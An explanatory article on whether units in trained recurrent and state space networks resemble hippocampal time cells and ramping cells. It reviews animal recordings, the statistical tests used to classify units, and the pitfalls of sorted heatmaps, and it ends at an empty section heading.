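# Testing whether units in trained sequence models resemble the brain's time cells

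## Time cells, ramping cells and the networks compared with them

Time cells are neurons that each fire at a particular moment in an interval. One cell might fire about two seconds after a delay begins, on trial after trial, and stay mostly quiet otherwise, while another fires at five seconds. Neuroscientists have studied them most in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that memory for events depends on, and have found similar neurons in several other brain regions and in species from mice to humans. When researchers train an artificial neural network to compare durations or to hold an item in memory across a delay, they often find units whose activity peaks one after another, and others whose activity rises or falls steadily throughout. This resemblance could help explain why brains contain time cells and what the units do in the network, but how much it can explain depends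 on the tests used to establish it, which come from work on animals.

### Recording neurons through a delay

Many neurons in the rat hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. To see what these neurons do when the place stays the same, Pastalkova and colleagues (2008), in *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus*, had rats run in a wheel. The wheel was part of a figure-eight maze where the rats had to alternate left and right turns, so a rat in the wheel had to remember which way to go next. One rat ran for 10 seconds at a time and two others for 20, at a fairly constant speed, always facing the same way, with their heads in nearly the same position. If landmarks alone drove the neurons, a few place cells should have fired throughout the run while the rest stayed silent.

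The set of active cells kept changing during the run. A typical burst lasted about a second and recurred at the same point on later runs, and at almost every moment at least one recorded neuron was active. By the group's criteria, 32 percent of the neurons recorded in the wheel had at least one such burst. Most cells also had smaller peaks at other times. Runs before a left turn produced different sequences from runs before a right turn. Rats that ran in a wheel with nothing to remember rarely showed this kind of firing. This fits an older experiment by Czurkó and colleagues in which, according to the review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a small percentage of cells fired for as long as the rat ran. Pastalkova and colleagues called their neurons "episode" cells, and the name "time cell" came into use later.

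Such data come from electrodes or imaging. Electrodes are fine wires, often in bundles of four (tetrodes), that pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons. Software then uses each spike's shape to assign it to a cell. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons that carry a fluorescent marker, which brightens when calcium enters a firing cell. Imaging measures timing less precisely than electrodes but covers more cells for longer. UCLA Health's *Brain 'time cells' help us remember the sequence of events* describes an experiment in which mice had to remember an odor for a few seconds while researchers watched hundreds of their neurons at once. The researchers could follow the same neurons over many weeks.

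A neuron may fail to fire at its usual time on one trial and fire early on the next, so researchers repeat the delay many times and average the cell's activity at each moment to get its temporal tuning curve. In *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022) recorded 625 hippocampal neurons in four rats that ran on a treadmill for eight seconds while remembering an object. They identified 159 time cells using standard criteria, then dropped 14 whose peaks lay too close to either end of the delay and another 14 with fewer than 20 usable trials, which left 131. Experimenters also partly choose when the delay starts. Cao and colleagues started the clock when the rat broke a laser beam halfway along the treadmill, and found that some cells fired later on trials when the rat had taken longer to reach the beam.

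Many neurons contribute nothing to a time cell sequence. Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, recorded 377 hippocampal neurons under four combinations of delay length and treadmill setting. In each combination, only about a third of the cells averaged more than half a spike per second during the delay, and 181 did not reach that rate in any of the four. A published plot of a sequence therefore shows a selected minority of the cells near the electrodes.

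### Three kinds of time-tuned neuron

A time cell is a neuron that fires reliably at a particular moment of a delay or other interval. An animal does not have to be running for its time cells to fire. Omer, Las and Ulanovsky (2023), in *Contextual and pure time coding for self and other in the hippocampus*, recorded from fruit bats that hung motionless after landing on a ball, and 190 of 391 hippocampal neurons fired at a consistent time after landing in at least one of three locations. The human evidence comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Umbach, Kantak and colleagues (2020), in *Time cells in the human hippocampus and entorhinal cortex support episodic memory*, tested 27 such patients, who studied lists of 12 or 15 words and later recalled what they could. Of 509 neurons, 79 behaved as time cells over the 30 to 40 seconds of study and 60 during recall, but only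 16 did both. Some of these cells were in the entorhinal cortex, the region next to the hippocampus that links it with the rest of the cortex.

Monkeys have neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex that respond to both the identity of a stimulus and the time since it appeared, as Zomorodi, Knauer and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsic persistent firing in CA1 encodes elapsed time across behaviorally relevant scales*. For rodents, the review *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* adds the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time*, a calcium-imaging study in rats, reports that the sequence of neural activity in the prefrontal cortex stayed stable over weeks, while the cells that marked the start or end of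 a trial kept changing.

A ramping cell is a neuron whose firing rises or falls steadily across an interval. In principle, one such cell is enough to tell how much time has passed, because each firing rate corresponds to one moment. A time cell distinguishes only its own moment from the others, so it takes a population to cover a whole delay. Ramping cells appear alongside sequences of time cells in the prefrontal cortex. Toso and colleagues also studied them in the striatum of rats comparing the lengths of two vibrations, as Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) recount in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*. In patients, Umbach and colleagues found that 25 of 51 entorhinal neurons and 158 of 458 hippocampal neurons were ramping cells.

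A temporal context cell is an entorhinal neuron that responds to an event and then relaxes gradually, at a rate that differs from cell to cell. Fast cells carry information about the last second or so, and slow cells keep changing long after the fast ones have settled. The idea comes from a finding by Moser, Tsao and colleagues (2018), who showed in *Integrating time from experience in the lateral entorhinal cortex* that the population activity of this region in freely foraging rats carries information about time on scales from seconds to hours. According to Takehara-Nishiuchi (2022), in *Neuronal Code for Episodic Time in the Lateral Entorhinal Cortex*, the rats made 12 visits in all, of about four minutes each, to two boxes with differently colored walls, and the firing of roughly a fifth of the neurons drifted steadily up or down. Some ramps ran from entering a box to leaving it, and others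 ran through the whole session. In monkeys looking at pictures, Bright and colleagues found that about 30 percent of entorhinal cells changed their firing when a picture appeared and then returned to baseline, some within a few hundred milliseconds and some over as long as ten seconds. More recently, *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* extended the label to cells outside the entorhinal cortex, in monkeys watching videos.

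Ramping cells and temporal context cells are not cleanly separate, and the literature uses the names inconsistently. Umbach and colleagues call the drifting entorhinal neurons of rats ramping cells, while Zomorodi and colleagues call the gradually changing neurons of the same region temporal context cells. The confusion arises partly because the length of the recording affects the shape. Suppose a neuron's extra firing decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 seconds, so that about 37 percent of it remains after a minute. Over an eight-second delay it drops by only an eighth, in a nearly straight line that would pass for a ramp. Five minutes of recording would show the curve. Either shape can also reflect the time until a future event instead of the time since a past one. Cao and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed prefrontal recordings from rodents that had to reproduce an interval, and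 found "past cells", which peaked at the start and relaxed exponentially, and "future cells", which rose exponentially up to the moment of the planned action.

### Sequence models and their hidden units

A sequence model is a network that processes its inputs in order and carries information from earlier steps to later ones in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Each number is a hidden unit, and the networks of Lin and colleagues had 128 of them. Researchers can track one unit's value through a delay, then average and plot the resulting curve as if it were a neuron's firing rate. The similarity may end there, since most such units emit no spikes, their values can be negative, and the experimenter can read every unit at every step, whereas an electrode records only nearby cells.

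A recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state, using the same weights at every step. Training adjusts these weights. During an empty delay, when no informative input arrives, the units' activity keeps changing because the hidden state still feeds back into itself.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and uses as multipliers. Separate gates scale the network's stored values, new input and output, so it can keep a value almost unchanged for hundreds of steps or discard it immediately.

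Between inputs, the hidden state of a state space model (SSM) evolves linearly, so each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, without gates. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose units do not influence one another between inputs, so each unit's activity during an empty delay depends only on its starting value and one learned constant of its own. This simplicity makes SSMs much easier to analyze than LSTMs. They were developed for control engineering and for processing long sequences, not to model the hippocampus.

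### Comparing durations and remembering an item

Experimenters mostly give these networks simplified versions of tasks that animals already perform. In the duration comparison task of Lin and colleagues, a network receives two stimuli separated by a fixed delay and must choose the longer. Each stimulus lasts between 10 and 40 seconds of simulated time, in five-second steps, and the two always differ in length. A network must register duration in some form to do well. Lin and colleagues' network chose correctly almost 100 percent of the time and, like animals, made more mistakes when the two durations were close. Lu and colleagues found the task too easy to separate an LSTM from an SSM, so they added a third stimulus. Their trained SSM networks picked the longest of the three 88 percent of the time.

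The other standard task requires remembering an item across a delay. In Lin and colleagues' version, delayed non-match to sample, the network sees one of two stimuli, goes through a delay without stimuli, and earns a reward for choosing the stimulus it did not see. Matching tasks reward the opposite choice, and alternating in a maze, as the wheel-running rats did, places a similar demand on memory. The right answer does not depend on the length of the delay, so a network could in principle solve the task by holding one value constant. Peaks spread across such a delay must therefore have a cause other than the need to measure time.

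In both studies, the network learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct choices, and was trained both to act and to predict future reward. Once their networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy, Lin and colleagues froze the weights and recorded every unit's activity over 5,000 further trials, as the equivalent of an electrode recording.

### Why researchers make the comparison

Some researchers compare networks with time cells to explain the brain. Recordings show that time cells exist, but not whether evolution favored this particular code or whether almost any system that solves such problems ends up with it. If a network trained only for reward develops units with the same tuning, the demands of the task might explain the neurons' tuning too. Lu and colleagues object that earlier work with recurrent networks reproduced these patterns without explaining why a circuit would favor them.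 They propose that the patterns are an efficient way to compress the recent past.

Others want to run experiments that are impractical in animals. Researchers disagree about whether time cells serve memory (Yuan and colleagues conclude that they do not). The direct test would be to disable only the time cells, only at the relevant moment, and observe behavior. This is very hard in a living hippocampus, where time cells lie among other neurons and often also act as place cells, but it takes only a few lines of code in a network. Lin and colleagues could also change the task freely and train 50 copies of a network from different random starting points, whereas an animal laboratory has perhaps four or five rats.

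The comparison can also help people who study the network itself. Hidden units come unlabeled, and neuroscience has ready-made labels and decades of practice in applying them. A unit that peaks three seconds into every delay looks like part of a clock, for example, but Lin and colleagues warn that intuitive-looking tuning may be a poor guide to what a unit contributes. Some engineers build the cells in instead of looking for them. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* builds both time cells and temporal context cells into deep networks, so their presence there is not evidence about what training produces.

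Both Lin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues call their artificial units "time cells" and "ramping cells". These names are convenient, but they assume the resemblance being tested. It is safer to reserve them for neurons. A hidden unit whose activity rises or falls steadily can be called a ramping unit, and one that passes a test used to identify time cells can be called a time-cell-like unit, which implies nothing about its function.

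## How a single unit is classified as tuned to time

To decide which hidden units resembled time cells or ramping cells, Lin and colleagues used a procedure from neuroscience. Shikano, Ikegaya and Sasaki had applied it in 2021 to neurons in the hippocampus and striatum that track time over minutes, and Lu and colleagues later extended it to state space models. The researcher records a trained network, averages each unit's activity into a temporal tuning curve, and tests whether the curve ramps steadily, whether activity is concentrated at particular moments, and whether the curve looks the same on different trials. Neuroscientists developed these steps for noisy cells recorded over a limited number of trials, and several of the steps work differently on a network.

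### From recordings to a tuning curve

Because the weights are frozen, a unit's tuning cannot drift during the 5,000 trials that Lin and colleagues recorded. Lu and colleagues report 1,000 trials in their methods section but 5,000 in their results. An LSTM unit has both a stored value and an output, so the researcher has to choose which to record. Lin and colleagues used the output, which lies between −1 and 1. Each unit in Lu and colleagues' SSM holds a complex number, and they plotted its real part.

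Lin and colleagues then scaled each unit's values to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest value over the 5,000 trials and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. They averaged the scaled values over trials to get the tuning curve. Lu and colleagues list the same tests but mention range scaling only for their heatmaps.

Scaling removes information about how strongly a unit responds. A unit that only moves between 0.500 and 0.501 looks the same afterward as one that ranges from −1 to 1. Lin and colleagues set no minimum response size, though animal researchers usually do, because a cell that fires only a few spikes in a session can appear tuned by chance. The minimum and maximum used for scaling come from individual trials, not from the average, so one unusual trial can compress the rest of a unit's activity into a narrow range.

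Averaging over all trials can hide tuning as well. Suppose a unit's activity rises through the delay after one stimulus and falls at the same rate after the other. Each response is a clear ramp, but their average is flat, so the unit would pass neither test. Researchers who expect a cell to respond differently to different stimuli therefore often compute a separate curve for each trial type.

### Testing for a ramp

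To find ramping units, Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each tuning curve. A unit became a candidate if the fit had a p-value of at most 0.05 and a correlation of at least 0.9. The p-value is the probability of finding a linear trend at least this strong if activity had no linear relation to time. The correlation measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Falling ramps also count, so the threshold must apply to the correlation's absolute value.

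Only the correlation affects whether a unit passes this test, because a correlation of 0.9 over five or more time steps always gives a p-value below 0.05, and the delays in these studies last 20 to 40 steps. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because it assumes that the points vary independently around the line, while each value of a hidden unit depends on the one before.

A unit's activity can have a correlation of 0.9 with a straight line and still be quite curved. For example, a unit that decays exponentially and loses 95 percent of its starting activity by the end of the delay drops steeply and then levels off. Its correlation with a straight line is still about −0.94, so it counts as a ramping unit. Exponentially decaying units pass the cutoff when their time constant is more than roughly a quarter of the delay. Over eight seconds, a unit with a time constant of three seconds would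 pass and one with a time constant of one second would fail, although both follow the same kind of curve. The test therefore cannot separate ramping cells from temporal context cells.

Real neurons ramp in this uneven way. Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, trained mice to track time or distance in virtual reality to collect a reward. They found a group of hippocampal neurons whose firing rose rapidly and together when the mouse started moving, then fell at a different rate in each neuron. A straight-line test would split this group in two if the rates of decline were on both sides of its cutoff.

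### Temporal information

The test for a time-cell-like unit uses temporal information, a score for how unevenly a unit's activity is spread over time. The formula comes from Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, who devised it in the early 1990s mainly to measure how much a place cell's firing reveals about a rat's location. With time in the place of location, it reads:

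I = Σₜ p(t) λ(t) log₂( λ(t) / λ )

Here t is a time bin, a short slice of the interval, and the sum runs over all bins. λ(t) is the unit's average activity in bin t, which for a neuron is its firing rate in spikes per second. λ is the unit's average activity over the whole interval, Σₜ p(t) λ(t). The weight p(t) is the share of recorded time that falls in bin t. If the delay has a fixed length, every bin has the same weight, but if delays vary, late bins occur on fewer trials and have smaller weights. The logarithm has base 2, so for spikes the result is in bits per second.

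Skaggs and colleagues give the example of a cell that fires only on the left half of a platform, where the rat spends half its time. One spike halves the possible locations, which is one bit of information. A cell that fires only in one quarter of the platform gives two bits per spike, or slightly less if it also fires occasionally elsewhere. If the left-half cell fires ten times a second while the rat is there, it averages five spikes per second and the formula gives five bits per second. Dividing the score by the average rate λ gives bits per spike, which measures how selective the cell is regardless of how much it fires.

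The formula follows from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Skaggs and colleagues considered a window so short, with length Δt, that a neuron can fire at most once. The chance of a spike is λ(t)Δt in bin t and λΔt overall. They put these probabilities into the definition of mutual information and kept only the largest terms. The terms for "no spike" then cancel, and dividing the rest by Δt gives the formula above. The derivation assumes that the signal consists of spikes, so the score does not automatically apply to other signals.

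A hidden unit emits no spikes, so applying the score to its activity can give misleading results. Suppose a delay has four equal time bins and a unit's activity in them is (0, 0, 0, 4), with an average of 1. The zero bins contribute nothing, because x log₂ x approaches zero as x does. The last bin contributes ¼ × 4 × log₂(4/1) = 2, so the score is 2. Now add 4 to every bin, which gives (4, 4, 4, 8) and an average of 5. The first three bins contribute ¼ × 4 × log₂(4/5) ≈ −0.32 each, and the last contributes ¼ × 8 × log₂(8/5) ≈ 1.36, for a total of about 0.39. The score has fallen by about four fifths, although the shape of the curve and the height of its peak above the baseline have not changed.

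This behavior makes sense for a neuron. Its firing rate can't fall below zero, and each spike carries less information about time if the cell fires constantly than if it fires only at the right moment. A hidden unit's activation, however, can be negative. Shifting the same curve down to (−1, −1, −1, 3) makes its average zero and leaves some of the ratios without a logarithm, so the score is undefined. Researchers therefore have to rescale activations before using the formula, and the choice of rescaling affects the result.

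The table below lists several patterns over four equal bins, with each pattern's score, its score divided by average activity, and the mutual information between activity and time. The last column assumes that the unit has no noise and that an observer can read its exact value.

| Activity in the four bins | Temporal information | Divided by average activity | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
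| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| (4, 4, 4, 8) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| (−1, −1, −1, 3) | undefined | undefined | 0.81 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 2.00 |

Scaling each tuning curve to its own range would turn all of the first four patterns into (0, 0, 0, 1), which scores 0.50. This removes the effect of the arbitrary baseline, but it treats a dip differently from a peak. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) marks the last bin as precisely as (0, 0, 0, 1) does, yet it scores 0.31. In an LSTM, the difference between a dip and a peak has no significance, because flipping the sign of a unit, and of the weights into and out of it, doesn't change what the network does.

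The ramp in the bottom row has the lowest score of the scaled patterns, although its value identifies every bin exactly. Over 40 steps, the length of the delay in Lin and colleagues' memory task, a straight ramp from 0 to 1 scores only about 0.15, while an observer who can read the unit exactly can tell which step it is from that value alone, which amounts to 5.3 bits. For hidden units, the score therefore measures how peaked the curve is. It does not measure how much information a unit carries about time, even though it is nominally in bits.

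Researchers who image neurons face a milder version of the same problem, because a fluorescence signal is continuous and its amplitude depends on the fluorescent marker. Climer and Dombeck (2021), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging*, simulated 10,000 neurons that carried a known amount of information about a mouse's position. The formula recovered that amount well from the simulated spikes. When they converted the spikes into fluorescence with the properties of a common marker, GCaMP6f, the bits-per-second score was on average 96 percent too low. The score was still proportional to the correct value, by a factor that depended on the height and duration of the marker's response.

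Dividing by average activity cancels that factor, as the first two rows of the table show. The divided score stayed within 5 percent of the true value on average for neurons carrying up to 1.8 bits per spike, but fell well below it for neurons carrying more than about 3 bits, because slow fluorescence blurs sharp peaks. The score also cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of bins, which is 5.9 for the 60 bins Climer and Dombeck used. Comparing a network's scores with a neuron's would require the same number of bins and the same treatment of the baseline, and even then the neuron's noise would affect only its own score.

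### Shuffles and split halves

Random fluctuations also produce uneven curves, so a raw score is hard to judge. Lin and colleagues therefore compared each unit with scrambled versions of itself. They shifted the activity on each trial by a random number of time steps, wrapping whatever ran off the end of the interval back to the beginning, and averaged the shifted trials into a new curve. They did this 100 times per unit and counted a unit as a candidate time-cell-like unit if its temporal information was above the 99th percentile of the scrambled scores. Skaggs and colleagues had used nearly the same control for place cells. They shifted the spikes in time relative to the rat's path 100 times and required a score at least 2.29 standard deviations above the average shifted score, which is about equally strict if the scores follow a bell curve.

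Each unit is compared only with its own scrambled data, so the arbitrary scaling affects the label much less than the score. However, the comparison does depend on the number of trials. Shifting preserves the peak on each trial but misaligns it with the peaks on other trials, so the average over many trials is nearly flat. If a unit responded identically on all n trials, the variance of a scrambled curve would be about 1/n of the original's, and for shallow curves the temporal information shrinks in the same proportion. With 5,000 trials, such a unit's real score would be thousands of times larger than its scrambled scores, however small the original variation was.

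So hidden units pass this test easily. A unit passes if its activity changes over the delay in any repeatable way, which is also why nearly all the units in Lin and colleagues' untrained networks pass. A neuron can easily fail if it fires unreliably over 20 or 30 trials. Running more than 100 shuffles would make the 99th percentile more stable, since with 100 it depends on only the one or two highest scores, but it would not make the test stricter.

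Lin and colleagues also required both kinds of candidate to be reliable. They computed one tuning curve from the odd-numbered trials and another from the even-numbered trials, and required the correlation between them to exceed the 99th percentile of the correlations between 100 pairs of scrambled curves. This check is useful in animals because a few bursts of firing on one trial can create a peak in the average that disappears in the other half of the data. It is less useful in the networks because they have no internal noise and Lin and colleagues reset the hidden state to zero after each trial, so two trials with the same stimulus unfold almost identically through the delay.

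A unit can be labeled both a ramp and time-cell-like. If a unit had already qualified as a ramp, Lin and colleagues subtracted the fitted line from its tuning curve and computed temporal information from the residual. A perfectly straight ramp leaves no residual, so it should not count as time-cell-like, but a curved ramp does leave one. For the exponential decay described earlier, the residual is high at both ends of the delay and low in the middle, and since it is the same on every trial, it can pass the shuffle test. The unit would then have both labels without having a peak at any moment inside the delay. The residual also always averages exactly zero, so the temporal information formula cannot be used on it without a further shift or rescaling, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues describe one.

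Using these criteria, Lu and colleagues classified 21.0 percent of the units in their trained SSM as time-cell-like and 61.8 percent as ramping. Lin and colleagues also found much higher percentages than animal studies that use the same criteria. They suggest this is because neurons are noisier and more often silent than the models' units, and because an animal has learned many things besides the task, so many of its neurons may be involved in something else. Noise directly affects the test, because weaker tuning is enough to pass when there is less noise and there are more trials.

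### Other ways to detect a time cell

Several other methods place more weight on the shape of the response. One is the ridge-to-background ratio, which Modi and colleagues introduced in 2014. The researcher averages some of the trials to find the time of a cell's peak. In the remaining trials, the researcher divides the activity in a 200-millisecond window around that time (the ridge) by the activity outside it (the background). Using separate trials prevents a random burst from determining where the window goes and then also counting as activity inside it. The researcher then repeats the calculation on trials shifted by random amounts. For hidden units, the ratio has the same weakness as temporal information, since adding a constant to the activity lowers it.

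Many animal studies use rules about the firing field, the part of the interval in which a cell is clearly active. These rules may require a minimum and maximum field width, a minimum response size, and a response on a minimum fraction of trials. They are easy to understand and exclude cells that a shuffle test alone would admit. However, their thresholds are conventions, and some have no equivalent in a network. For example, a noise-free unit responds on every trial, so requiring a response on a minimum fraction of trials would not exclude it.

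Mutual information can also be estimated without assuming spikes. One way is to sort the activity values into levels, sort time into bins, and count how often each level occurs in each bin. Mutual information compares these counts with what they would be if activity and time were unrelated:

MI = Σ p(t, a) log₂( p(t, a) / ( p(t) p(a) ) )

Here p(t, a) is the share of samples with activity level a in time bin t, and p(t) and p(a) are the overall shares of that bin and that level. Mutual information can handle negative activity, and if every level contains the same number of samples, neither shifting nor stretching the activity changes the result. In the table above, every pattern with one distinctive bin scores 0.81 bits, whether it is a peak or a dip. These properties make mutual information a fairer measure of how much information a hidden unit carries about time, but it is a poor detector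 of time cells because the ramp scores highest. Its value also depends on the number of levels, so a noise-free unit can approach the maximum just because the researcher chose fine levels.

Researchers use the name "mutual information" for different scores. Lin and colleagues use it for a score that extends the formula of Skaggs and colleagues to combinations of stimulus and time, replacing λ(t) with λ(s, t), the activity at time t after stimulus s. This score still assumes spikes, so its values are not comparable with those from the counting method.

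### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers cannot directly check a method for detecting time cells on real neurons, because nobody knows which ones are truly time cells. Ananthamurthy and Bhalla (2023), in *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms*, therefore built artificial recordings by inserting calcium signals from one mouse imaging session into the empty records of simulated cells. Each simulated time cell received one signal near its assigned moment on some of the trials. The other cells received signals only at random times or not at all. The researchers then varied the noise, signal width, timing precision, share of trials with a response, and amount of untimed background activity.

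The 567 simulated datasets each had 135 cells and 60 trials, for a total of 76,545 cells. In 297 datasets, one property varied while the others were kept unrealistically clean. Another 120 had more realistic values, and the last 150 added background activity. Half the cells were time cells, except in datasets where that proportion was deliberately varied.

Bhalla and colleagues ran ten algorithms for detecting time cells on the same data. Five used either temporal information, following a 2018 study by Mau and colleagues, or the height of the average peak. Three used the ridge-to-background ratio, which Bhalla's laboratory had developed. Two used a new score that combined estimates of noise, response frequency, signal width and timing precision. Some algorithms classified cells by comparing their scores with scores from shuffled data. Others used Otsu's method, a fast way to pick a cutoff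 that divides the scores into two groups.

Most algorithms classified more than 80 percent of cells correctly. Precision, the share of cells labeled as time cells that were correctly labeled, was nearly perfect. Recall, the share of true time cells that the algorithm found, was good for most algorithms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was above 0.75 for most algorithms. On the realistic datasets, the five algorithms that compared cells with shuffled data still performed well, while the new score and all the versions with Otsu's cutoff performed badly. Noise reduced the accuracy of most methods, but the share of trials with a response and the width of the signals had little effect.

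The methods agreed less than these averages suggest. The six best algorithms all agreed on only about 66 percent of cells. Of the four kinds of underlying score, only one pair had a correlation of about 0.6, and every other pair was below 0.4. In real recordings of 1,759 neurons from three mice, the number of time cells varied considerably with the algorithm, and one of the ridge-to-background versions found very few. Ananthamurthy and Bhalla got the best results on their synthetic data by counting a cell as a time cell when at least four of the ten algorithms classified it as one. Two animal studies that use different algorithms can therefore report different proportions of time cells even if their neurons behave alike.

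The benchmark supports the use of shuffle tests on calcium recordings but is less useful for networks. In its simulated calcium signals, the cells that are not time cells have no consistent timing, so the algorithms only had to separate consistent timing from random activity. Almost all units in a trained network have consistent timing, and the difficulty is telling whether a curve is a peak, a ramp, a decay or an oscillation. No simulated cell ramped, so the near-perfect precision on the benchmark does not show how often an algorithm would mistake a ramp for a time cell. The benchmark's equal split between time cells and other cells also raises precision. An algorithm that finds 80 percent of time cells and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others would have a precision of 94 percent if half the cells were time cells, but only 64 percent if a tenth were.

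### How a recent mouse study draws the line

Bigus, Bowler and colleagues (2025) give an example of the criteria used in current animal research in *Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*. Their mice smelled an odor twice, with a three-second gap, and learned to lick if the two presentations differed in length. The researchers imaged hundreds of hippocampal neurons over about 130 trials per session and averaged the activity for each trial type separately.

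Bigus and colleagues looked for a field, a continuous stretch in which the average response was at least about halfway from baseline to peak. The field had to last between 0.5 and 6 seconds, reach a fluorescence at least 6 percent above baseline, and contain activity on more than a third of the trials. Its mutual information with time also had to exceed that of 1,000 shuffled versions at p < 0.01. A cell with such a field in any type of trial was classified as a time cell.

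| Criterion | Lin and colleagues (hidden units) | Bigus and colleagues (mouse neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in each average | all 5,000 | one trial type from a session of about 130 |
| Minimum response | none | 6 percent above baseline |
| Width of the peak | no limit | 0.5 to 6 seconds |
| Consistency across trials | odd and even trials must correlate | active on more than a third of trials |
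| Score | temporal information | mutual information |
| Shuffles | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ramps | separate label, line subtracted before scoring | no separate category |

The mouse criteria look stricter than those of Cao and colleagues, yet they classified more cells as time cells: 39 to 59 percent of the imaged cells, depending on the stage of training, compared with about a quarter of the neurons in Cao and colleagues' treadmill experiment. The tasks and recording methods also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the criteria alone. Still, a claim such as "40 percent of the units are time cells" has little meaning without the criteria used to classify them.

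The mouse rules do not exclude ramps either. A neuron that ramped up steadily through a ten-second trial would be more than halfway to its peak for roughly the last five seconds, within the six-second limit, so it would count as a time cell with a late field. Cao and colleagues avoided some of these cases by dropping cells that peaked near either end of the delay, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues adopted this rule. Applying it to a network would remove many of the ramps and decays from the time-cell-like group without requiring any new measurement.

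## Sorted heatmaps as evidence of a sequence

To show that many units form a sequence, researchers usually draw a peak-sorted heatmap. Each row is one unit's temporal tuning curve, with time running from left to right and color showing activity. They order the rows by when each curve peaks, earliest first. The high values then form a diagonal band from top left to bottom right, which looks like activity passing from one unit to the next. Lin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both present their networks this way.

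Sorting alone can produce the band, because every curve has a highest point and sorting by that point puts the high values on a diagonal. If the 128 units in one of Lin and colleagues' networks peaked at random moments of a 40-step delay, the sorted peaks would usually lie within about two steps of a straight line. Scaling each row to its own range makes the problem worse, and recording more trials does not help, because averaging shrinks the random fluctuations but scaling stretches them back.

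### A sequence from the digits of pi

The digits of pi have no known pattern, so they can stand in for noise. The first 120 decimals fill twelve rows of ten. The first six rows represent the activity of six units averaged over one half of the trials, and the next six represent the same units averaged over the other half. Smoothing replaces each of a row's eight inner digits with twice that digit plus its two neighbors. The table orders the units by their peaks in the first half. If two time steps tie, the earlier one counts as the peak.

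| Unit | First half, steps 1 to 8 | Peak step | Second half, steps 1 to 8 | Peak step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 33, 32, 28, 17, 10, 16, 23, 22 | 1 | 14, 18, 24, 22, 10, 10, 25, 35 | 8 |
| E | 27, 24, 30, 30, 22, 22, 18, 7 | 3 | 13, 8, 17, 20, 16, 22, 25, 17 | 7 |
| A | 10, 11, 20, 25, 19, 19, 19, 16 | 4 | 25, 16, 8, 10, 22, 24, 16, 17 | 1 |
| D | 7, 12, 26, 28, 17, 15, 26, 24 | 4 | 13, 9, 5, 10, 15, 13, 19, 29 | 8 |
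| F | 23, 12, 11, 25, 27, 24, 26, 21 | 5 | 15, 20, 15, 8, 9, 18, 22, 21 | 7 |
| C | 18, 17, 13, 17, 22, 16, 14, 25 | 8 | 22, 18, 18, 11, 10, 19, 22, 17 | 1 |

In the first half, the six peak values average 28 and the other 42 average 19, so a heatmap would have a clear band. In the second half, the same six positions average about 13 and the rest 17.5, so the band disappears. The six positions average less than the rest only by chance, and over many such examples the two averages would be equal. Sorting the second half by its own peaks would bring a band back, with the units in the order A, C, E, F, B, D.

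### Sorting on one half of the trials

Held-out sorting checks a heatmap of real data by ordering the rows using some trials and displaying the others. Shahbaba, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events*, recorded from five rats that smelled odors in a learned order. They ordered the neurons in their heatmaps by averages from the whole session, which they describe as standard in time cell studies. As a control, they split the trials in three different ways (first half against second, alternate quarters, odd against even), sorted on one part and tested on the other.

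The results were noisier, but a statistical model could still work out the time since odor onset from the neurons' firing better than chance. This is better evidence than a visible band in a heatmap, because the model doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The results were weaker for the longer sequence of five odors. With half the data, decoding reached the usual significance threshold in only two of the five rats, but it did so in all five when the researchers left out the last odor, which had the fewest trials.

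Rows can also be ordered by measures other than peak time. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) imaged hundreds of neurons in mice running on a wheel in darkness. They ordered the cells first by how strongly each correlated with one chosen cell, and then by each cell's contribution to the two main patterns of population activity. Both orderings showed sequences lasting from tens of seconds to minutes, often repeating without a break. The sequences remained when the ordering came from a subset of the data and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. Repetition is also a useful check, because a single order has to fit every recurrence.

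Held-out sorting is too easy for a trained network to pass, as is the odd-even check on single units. Because there is almost no noise, both halves of the trials give nearly the same curves, whatever their shape. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, writing that in recurrent circuits sorting by peak time "is bound to result in a sequence".

### Time-shifted data and the ridge-to-background ratio

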